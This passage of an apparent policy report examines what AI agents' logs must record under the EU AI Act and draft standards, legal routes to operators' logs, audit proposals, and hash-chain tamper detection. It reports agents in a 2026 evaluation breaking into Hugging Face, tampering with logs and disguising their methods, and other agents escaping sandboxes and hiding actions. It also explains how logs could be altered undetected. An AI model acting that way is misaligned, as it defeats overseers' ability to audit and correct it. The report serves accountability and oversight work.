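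An operator can cite such risks to justify a redaction, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the reason is genuine. The right to comment on redactions is therefore very important. If METR can state publicly that a redaction was unjustified, Anthropic has to consider how that will look before it removes embarrassing material. The right is weaker if the evaluator worries that it won't be invited back after using it.

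Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" companies may be premature because they don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Under Zhao and colleagues' test for an auditable claim, even an evaluator with full access to Anthropic's systems could not verify a statement such as "the risk is low" until the company specified what evidence would count against it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators need relevant skills and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators can't easily repeat a test when only one team has seen the data.

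All these agreements are with companies that develop models. Many deployed agents have a different operator, such as a bank that runs an agent on a hosted model. Permission from Anthropic to search its own systems wouldn't give an evaluator access to the bank's logs, and under a no-storage agreement Anthropic might not even have the model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator would have to negotiate separately with the bank, and could read only what the bank's software had recorded.

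## What logging standards require operators to record

Few rules yet specify what an operator's software must record. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for some agents, but not before December 2027. Technical standards are more specific about what a log should contain, but several are still drafts and none binds an operator by itself.

### Which agents the EU's logging rules will cover

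Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

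Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not on how powerful its model is. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* compares an agent that summarises internal documents, which may have few duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. Connecting the summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants could change its classification. By the same reasoning, a bank's agent for assessing people's loan applications would be high-risk, but its invoice-paying agent usually would not. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that involving a person in each decision doesn't remove high-risk status. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't remove it either, according to another law firm, Gowling WLG.

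General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on how the seller presents the product. If the instructions, advertising and terms of service describe an agent as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. On this reading, an assistant sold for any kind of office work would need the Act's logging functions even if a customer used it only to book travel. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding.

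The Act's duties fall on providers, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it professionally. An operator is usually a deployer and may also be a provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the agent high-risk. A bank that connected a general office agent to loan applications could take on these duties unintentionally.

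The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Agents on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Operators often replace the models behind their agents, so whether older agents remain exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

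### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring of it after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

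For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article also requires the log to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for agents. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session, and the aai-institute's *Record-keeping* finds no specific guidance on what data systems other than remote biometric identification should record.

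*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act as prescribing outcomes, such as traceability, and leaving the architecture open. This is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, but it means the provider and the operator decide whether an agent's log includes the recipient of an email.

Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period, and banks keep the logs with the documentation that financial law requires.

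Six months is much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025, but it can still be too short. If the rules had applied to the invented firm's email of 4 March 2026, and six months was an appropriate period, the firm could have deleted the log entry in early September, before a person who discovered the email in October knew to ask for it.

Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must keep only the logs they control. If the provider hosts the agent and the customer can't export the log, the duty falls on the provider. If a private person runs the agent on their own computer, the duty may fall on nobody. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, and that a person running an agent at home is provider, deployer and overseer at once. The paper overstates the person's duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer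 excludes personal, non-professional use. Few of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III are private, so this gap is probably small.

Public authorities can demand logs under separate powers. Articles 12, 19 and 26 themselves don't give customers, people affected by an agent or independent evaluators any right to read the logs.

Article 14 may push operators to record more, because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a log that doesn't show whether a message contained protected information could satisfy Article 12 but be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. However, Article 14 is about being able to watch and interrupt the system, so even an excellent log read months later doesn't prove that anyone could have intervened at the time.

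### Technical standards for agents' logs

The international standard closest to Article 12 is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. National standards bodies finished voting on a draft in February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had become a final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was then at the earlier stage of public enquiry. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international text 2026 but still describes the European adoption as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists European publication for June 2027, which would be less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

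According to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for the events. The standard is meant for use with a risk management system, so the operator's own view of risk may strongly influence which events it logs. The scope statement doesn't list individual fields, set a retention period or provide for outsiders to read the logs.

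Two drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 300-1 and AI 200-2, do not set a standard for logging deployed agents. Zhao and colleagues quote the initial public version of each. AI 300-1 covers "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaves whole systems to future work. It can help an evaluator learn about a model, but it doesn't tell an operator how to record an agent's actions. AI 200-2 concerns evaluations and warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for the quality that matters.

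Zhao submitted two comments to NIST in September 2026. One proposed documenting the versions of an agent's tool descriptions along with the model, and the other proposed that evaluation records specify exactly what the evaluators tested. An operator can change what an agent does by changing its tools and leaving the model as it is, so the model version alone doesn't identify the agent.

#### Seven minimum fields

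The most specific list comes from an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing identity and permission standards could apply to agents. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and in September draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00 replaced it. Zhao and colleagues used this draft for their rule that a confirmation in a chat window isn't an authorization. It is still a work in progress, and its requirements apply only to those who choose to implement it.

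The July version requires each operator to record at least seven things in its audit events. Most of the example entries below come from Zhao and colleagues' records of the 4 March email.

| Minimum field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | The document agent |
| The user or system it acted for, if any | "alvarez" |
| The resource or tool | "send_email" |
| The action requested and the authorization decision | Send; allowed |
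| The time and an identifier linking related records | 10:02:14; "tx-19" |
| Any security assessment or risk level that influenced the decision | Hypothetically, "normal risk" |
| Any withdrawal of permission or other remedy, with its cause | None |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the record of a requested action doesn't have to include the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. Operators don't have to record the model version either. The agent's identifier is supposed to remain stable, so it doesn't have to change when the operator replaces the model.

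The draft could be read more strictly, because it also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the agent's behaviour after a run, and reconstructing an email requires knowing where it was sent. But an operator checking its software against the seven fields could easily miss that implication. The draft only recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including delegated authority and intermediate calls. Many may struggle to do so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a NIST cybersecurity centre's observation that companies' audit systems weren't designed for agents that delegate to one another.

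The rules for approvals are also unfinished. The draft recommends turning a user's confirmation into a formal permission, for example through a request on the user's phone. It acknowledges that the existing protocol doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval partway through a run, which is when the need is likely to arise. A later proposal to the IETF adds that the July draft defines no signed record of the authorization decision. Another IETF draft proposes an audit architecture with additional logging for transparency.

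The July draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident but leaves the retention period to the operator's security policy. It gives outsiders no right to see the records.

#### Formats, security advice and principles

Operators adopt OpenTelemetry's conventions voluntarily, and so much in them is optional that two operators can both follow them and keep very different logs. The conventions define a data format, which doesn't determine how long an operator keeps log entries or who may read them.

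OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security advice, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications for 2026. Zhao and colleagues note that in entry ASI02, OWASP asks operators to log the details that determine an action's effect, which the IETF's seven fields omit. The advice is voluntary and gives nobody a right to inspect the logs.

In May 2026, Singapore convened AI companies, researchers and government institutes to discuss AI safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus document, which includes auditability among ten principles for managing agents' risks. This broad agreement is useful to a customer negotiating a contract, but it creates no duty to log anything. The companion report on agents acknowledges that practices vary considerably in maturity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports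 that Singapore's governance framework for agents also calls for traceability and auditability.

### One email under five instruments

An investigator looking into the 4 March email would probably want to know who it was sent to, whether anyone approved it, which version of the model wrote it, and what reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The table shows the information each instrument calls for. It omits ISO/IEC 24970 because the standard's public scope statement lists no fields, and it omits AI 200-2 because that document concerns evaluations.

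| Instrument | Recipient | Approval | Model version | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| NIST AI 300-1 | No | No | Documents models, not which one ran | No |
| IETF draft, seven fields | Not required | Authorization decision | Not required | Not required |
| OpenTelemetry, default settings | Omitted | Omitted | Name of the model | Omitted |
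| OWASP agent guidance | Yes | No set field | No set field | No set field |

The Act might not apply to this email, since the agent only reads, summarises and sends documents. Even if it did, the firm could argue that it didn't need to record any of the four details for the purposes in Article 12. A regulator might disagree about the recipient, because sending a document to the wrong person is an obvious risk, and the text of the article doesn't settle which of them is right.

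None of these instruments clearly requires operators to record the model's reasoning, although METR and Redwood relied heavily on it to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One argument for leaving this optional is that written reasoning can be misleading.

The same gaps would affect a payment. The seven fields would show that an agent used the payment service, for whom, and what the decision was, but they could omit the amount and payee. The IETF draft describes short-lived "transaction tokens" that can carry the amount and prevent anyone from changing it. An operator could therefore enforce a payment limit correctly while keeping a minimum log that doesn't show the amount.

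#### Questions a compliant log can't answer

Suppose a client of the invented firm learns that a newspaper has a confidential document, and asks whether the firm's agent sent it. The firm has recorded all seven fields, protected them against tampering and stored them for six months. Its log shows that the agent sent eleven emails that day, each with permission, but not which of them, if any, went to the newspaper.

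Each email's identifier would let someone match the entries with the mail gateway's records, which do include the recipient. But the firm also holds those records, and none of these instruments gives the client a right to them. The newspaper's own copy might settle the matter, if the newspaper would share it.

Adding the recipient to the log would answer the client's question only if the log contained every email, and no extra field can show that it does. If the agent had sent a twelfth email through an unlogged connection, the firm could answer the client honestly and still be wrong.

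The firm might also claim that the agent it ran that day was the one it had documented for its customers. To check this, Zhao and colleagues would compare the model, the tool descriptions and the versions of controls such as the approval step with those in the documentation. A log can fill the seven fields without recording any of these. If the firm had switched off the approval step for an afternoon, its log could show that the system allowed every email but not that the rules had changed.

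### The case for recording less

A detailed log can harm the people it describes. An agent that handles someone's email may read about an illness or a divorce that has nothing to do with its task, and a complete log would preserve that information. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) accordingly lists deletion policies, which keep only necessary records, among the things an assessor should check.

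An operator can partly answer this objection by storing fingerprints of the recipient's address and the attachment. If the client in the example had a copy of the leaked document, the firm could compare that copy's fingerprint with those in the log without having kept the document. Fingerprints of email addresses give weaker protection, because anyone who obtains the log can compute fingerprints for a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then an outside evaluator needs the key or the operator's help to check an address.

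An evaluator also can't tell from a fingerprint whether a message was deceptive or disclosed something private. For high-risk work, an operator could keep the full text for a short period and the fingerprints for longer, although a complaint might arrive after the operator has deleted the text.

Logs can also help attackers. Kasselman and colleagues warn that someone who finds an access token, a digital pass that lets an agent use a service, in a log file or crash report could use it to make different requests. They recommend logging only an identifier or fingerprint of the token. An auditor loses almost nothing, because the identifier is enough to find the matching permission. Prompts and tool results are harder to protect because they may contain passwords or trade secrets in ordinary text. Restricting who can read them helps, but gives the operator another reason to refuse an outside evaluator.

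Cost is a weaker argument than it first appears. An agent's model usually receives the earlier conversation again at every step, so a log that saves each complete prompt stores the same text many times. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and a run has 100 steps. Saving every complete prompt would take:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Saving only what each step added to the prompt would take 100,000 tokens per run, about one fiftieth as much as saving the complete prompt at every step. At roughly four bytes per token, a million such runs would need about 0.4 terabytes instead of 20.

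A reader of the smaller log has to rebuild each prompt from the pieces. The rebuilt prompt will be wrong if the harness shortened or rearranged the conversation before sending it to the model and didn't record the change. An operator can expose such errors by storing a hash of each complete prompt, which takes only a few dozen bytes per step.

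## Legal routes to an operator's logs

An operator can refuse a researcher who asks for its logs, but a regulator or a court may be able to force it to hand them over. The EU's AI Act explicitly lets authorities demand an AI system's logs, but not before December 2027. In the United States, a court has ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chat records. The people who read such records are mostly officials and opposing lawyers, who usually have to keep them confidential.

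| Route | Who can demand records | What it takes | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 21 | A national authority | A reasoned request about a high-risk system | The authority, in confidence |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | A question about a general-purpose model's compliance or risks | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A national regulator, for a vetted researcher | An approved project on the risks of a very large platform | The researcher |
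| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose personal data the operator holds | A request | That person |
| US civil lawsuit | Either side | A live claim to which the records are relevant | Lawyers and their experts, often under a protective order |

### What European regulators can demand

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a competent authority access to the system's automatically generated logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority doesn't have to wait for an accident or a complaint. It can also request any information it needs to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider only has to give access to logs under its control, and the authority must keep what it learns confidential. The article does not give access to researchers, auditors or injured people.

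Article 21 and the logging duties both apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A bank that runs another company's agent may hold the only log, but it is usually a deployer rather than a provider, so Article 21 doesn't cover it. Deployers have a separate duty to cooperate with the authorities. The Act also extends the EU's general product-safety powers to deployers, so an authority can demand documents and data from the bank or inspect its premises without notice.

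The bank's financial supervisor would normally do this work, which could help because a supervisor who already sees the bank's payment records can check whether the agent's log is missing any payments. Other sectors have different authorities. Article 74, reproduced in the legal commentary *Article 74* (2024), makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for most EU institutions.

An authority investigating an agent may also need information about the model, which another company may have built. If the authority has tried and failed to get that information, Article 75 of the EU AI Act lets it ask for help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office then enforces access and has up to 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. If one company developed both the model and the agent, the AI Office can also supervise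 the agent.

The Commission has had its own enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and fine a provider that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and no other part of the Act could give an outside evaluator legal backing. But the Act describes the experts' access as access to the model and its source code, neither of which would show whether an agent sent a particular email. The Commission might be able to obtain transcripts through its power to request information, but no public case shows it doing so.

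### When an operator must report an incident

Authorities can ask better questions if they know something went wrong. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This duty will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

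California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law would require a report from a bank that only runs an agent on another company's model.

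The definitions are narrow too. In California, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate they had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. The test they were taking was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

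Most misbehaviour by agents probably falls below this threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These included sandbox escapes and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. Any auditor would want to know about such incidents, but they can happen without injuring anyone.

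Outside evaluators learn little even when an incident is reported. A California incident report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach a log, and the report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries.

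US federal law imposes no comparable duty. OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports. Such a rule would cover far more incidents than California's, because it wouldn't depend on injury or catastrophe.

### Researchers and people named in the log

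The AI Act and the two state laws give independent researchers no right to an agent's logs. The nearest working model for such a right is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, draws this comparison and notes that the EU regards researchers' access as sometimes indispensable to holding platforms accountable.

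A researcher applies to a national regulator with a project on the platform's systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, can protect the data and will publish the findings for free. The regulator then sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

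This route opened fully only in October 2025, so it has a short record. But it solves two problems METR had with voluntary access. The company doesn't choose the researcher, and it can't refuse just because it would rather not share.

Article 40 won't help with most agents, such as a bank's payment system or a law firm's document assistant, because they aren't part of a very large platform. A researcher might be able to use it to study a shopping agent built into a large marketplace, if the project concerned risks to the public and the marketplace had kept the records.

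People named in a log have a separate right under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them and what it used the data for. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his records. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the date and purpose of each consultation, but not normally to the employees' names, because employees have rights too. An AI agent has no such rights, so a customer could argue for more detail about what it did, though that argument is untested.

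People who request their data from an operator see only the log entries about themselves, and the operator can withhold parts that would expose other people or its trade secrets. Researchers could ask many volunteers to request their data and then pool the results, but the volunteers might differ a great deal from the agent's other users.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Lawsuits can reach further in the United States, where each side can demand relevant records from the other, unless producing them would be unreasonably burdensome, and can subpoena outsiders. Someone suing over the invented firm's email of 4 March could ask for the agent's log and the mail gateway's records, then subpoena the recipient for its copy. They could then make the kind of comparison needed given Zhao and colleagues' coverage result.

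The largest test so far concerns chat logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news organisations joined. The plaintiffs sought the logs to check whether ChatGPT reproduced their work. Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025) reports that they also wanted to rebut OpenAI's claim that they had "hacked" the chatbot to manufacture evidence.

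The news outlets suing OpenAI first had to keep it from deleting its ChatGPT logs. In June 2025 Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI to keep preserving them, over its objection that this threatened users' privacy, according to Law360. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

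OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and produce only conversations that involved the publishers' work, but both judges rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. For anyone auditing agents, the risk of relying on an operator's search is that it can miss relevant logs. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack captured less than a third of the attack. A random sample doesn't depend on the operator's search terms. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations.

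Random sampling, however, works badly for investigating a single incident. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI stores "tens of billions" of records. If it stores 20 billion, a random sample of 20 million would have a one in 1,000 chance of including any particular conversation. Someone investigating one email would need to request the record of the run involved.

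#### Who may read the conversations

OpenAI had to remove identifying information from the conversations, and a protective order limits who can see them. According to Analytics Insight, the order includes an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction, which normally keeps records from the suing companies' own staff. An evaluator hired by one side as an expert could read the logs, but couldn't use them in an unrelated study. The public learns what the lawyers put in open filings or present at trial.

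Removing names from logs barely weakens evidence about copied articles, but an investigator examining an agent's actions may need to know which account gave the instruction and which address received the document. A court could replace each name with a consistent code, so that readers could follow one person through the records without learning their identity.

The sample also leaves out the customers most likely to run agents for their businesses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says the ruling doesn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business customers or those who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

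In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these came from the period before OpenAI installed a filter to block reproduction of protected text. An auditor of an agent would often want logs from before a fix too, because later logs don't show the earlier behavior.

The publishers say they still haven't received everything. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They relied on an OpenAI employee's deposition, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A litigant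 who suspects that records are missing can question OpenAI's staff under oath, which METR had no power to do.

Litigation is slow, though. The voluntary review of the Hugging Face attack took weeks, but on 2 November 2026, almost three years after the Times sued, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

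### Inquiries into the July attack

A new lawsuit could test whether courts treat agents' logs the same way. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face attack violated the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that LASST isn't asking for damages but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

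If the case goes ahead, LASST could ask for the agents' transcripts and for records of the earlier incidents that OpenAI kept out of METR's review. It might not get them, because OpenAI could have the case dismissed, or admit that its agents broke in and argue that their reasoning is therefore irrelevant.

State officials may get access to an operator's logs sooner. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and that 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. A preservation instruction doesn't let anyone read the evidence, but it can stop a company from deleting logs on its usual schedule while investigators decide what to request. Attorneys general can generally compel documents under state consumer protection laws, and may share them with each other more readily than with researchers.

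Members of Congress have so far relied mostly on letters. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's review and allowed data on only a single week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked the company to describe every incident in which its agents escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted the reviewers' access (Capitol Releases, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the same month and objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

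A company can ignore a senator's letter, though doing so does it some political damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Senator Hawley's invitation to testify. A subpoena would be harder to refuse, and a committee that obtained logs could publish them or bring in outside experts. The politicians in charge would decide which extracts the public saw.

### Proposals to make access compulsory

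Stanford HAI's *Third-Party Auditor Access for AI Accountability* (2021) describes a more systematic scheme proposed that year by Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability. A national system would collect reports of harm and use them to prioritize audits. An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise their work. Certified auditors would get company data through a regulator and have legal protection against retaliation.

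Raji was thinking of systems such as facial recognition and automated teacher assessments, but the scheme also suits agents fairly well. A person harmed by an agent usually can't see its log, and a researcher with the skills to read the log may never hear about the harm. The regulator would connect the two people. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, because it could already demand information from companies, kept an incident database and had a process for vetting auditors.

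The main objections to researcher access concern trade secrets, security and privacy. To address them, NTIA recommended vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring what they can see. For trade secrets and security, it suggested an interface that lets researchers query the system without receiving a copy of it. For privacy, it pointed to collecting less personal data and obscuring sensitive details before storage.

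These replies are stronger for models than for logs. A researcher can learn a lot about a model by sending it inputs through an interface. But a researcher searching a log through a similar interface would see only what the operator's software returned, and would have to trust that it returned every matching record. A regulator could reduce this problem by copying the log and running the interface itself, but would then have to protect a large collection of sensitive records.

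Confidentiality can defeat the purpose of an audit if the auditor cannot publish anything. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires researchers to publish their results while protecting the underlying data, and the same compromise seems reasonable for audits of AI agents. An independent party would still have to settle disputes over redactions.

Deciding who qualifies as an auditor is also difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Raji conceded that algorithmic auditing had no professional code of conduct or agreed standard for a thorough audit. The oversight board would therefore have to create the profession while regulating it, and a government could appoint board members who favoured friendly auditors.

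#### The Senate hearing and current bills

Witnesses took up parts of this idea at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing on 30 September. In testimony that METR published (2026), Painter argued for giving policymakers "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from AI systems. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July evaluation, so the transcripts METR and Redwood received cover only about an eighth of them.

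LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes two recommendations that would affect logs directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted Congress to mandate disclosure of incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted developers to give qualified researchers employee-level access throughout development. Kokotajlo's rule would help after something had gone wrong, whereas researchers with the access Hobbhahn proposed might find incidents that the developer hadn't noticed or reported.

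Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Each plaintiff could then demand the relevant logs. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. Although it isn't an audit law, prosecutors and plaintiffs could use it to obtain evidence.

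Other proposals deal more directly with audits or disclosure. In July, six House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, with the Department of Commerce accrediting the auditors (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI supports compulsory third-party reviews. In September, senators proposed disclosure duties that the FTC would enforce (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). California's legislature has also advanced a framework for independent verification organisations (CSIS, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*).

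An audit of a model before release could satisfy a law of this kind without anyone reading a deployed agent's logs. To help with audits of deployed agents, a statute would have to explicitly cover execution logs, apply to operators as well as developers, and specify how long they must keep the records.

A public investigator could obtain an operator's logs after an incident without waiting for a lawsuit. Common Dreams quotes two experts who want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, with the power to compel documents and testimony and to work with outside specialists such as METR.

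## Technical proposals for logs that third parties can verify

An investigator who obtains a log through a court order still has to decide whether to believe it. Several technical methods make logs easier to check, and each detects a different kind of falsification. The simplest detect later edits to the log. Others detect agent software that falsifies its own record, or a provider that runs a cheaper model than it advertises. All of them have difficulty detecting events that nobody recorded.

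### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. As a toy example, suppose an agent pays three invoices, for $120, $450 and $80. The software starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each payment, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits.

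| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $120 | 0 × 7 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| Pay $450 | 120 × 7 + 450 = 1,290 | 290 |
| Pay $80 | 290 × 7 + 80 = 2,110 | 110 |

If someone later changes the second payment to $150, its fingerprint should be 990, but the log still contains 290, so the check fails. If they also replace 290 with 990, the check fails at the third fingerprint, which should now be 010 but is still 110.

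Deleting the third payment causes no error, because the first two fingerprints are still correct and a chain of two entries looks the same whether or not it once had a third.

An operator who controls the file can also change the second payment and recalculate everything after it. The new fingerprints, 120, 990 and 010, form a valid chain. To expose this, someone else must hold a checkpoint, which records the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. An outsider who had saved "3 entries, 110" would notice both the rebuilt chain, which ends in 010, and the shortened one, which has only two entries. An outsider whose last checkpoint was "2 entries, 290" would catch the changed payment but not the deletion.

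The operator can rewrite any log entry made since the last checkpoint. If an outsider collects a checkpoint every hour, an operator who notices an embarrassing payment may still have time to delete the record of it before the next one.

The toy function is also easy to cheat, since a payment of $1,450 has the same fingerprint as one of $450. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two entries with the same fingerprint. But even the best function only preserves what the software wrote, so if the agent paid $450 and the software logged $45, the chain preserves the incorrect amount.

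### Halo-record, a working example

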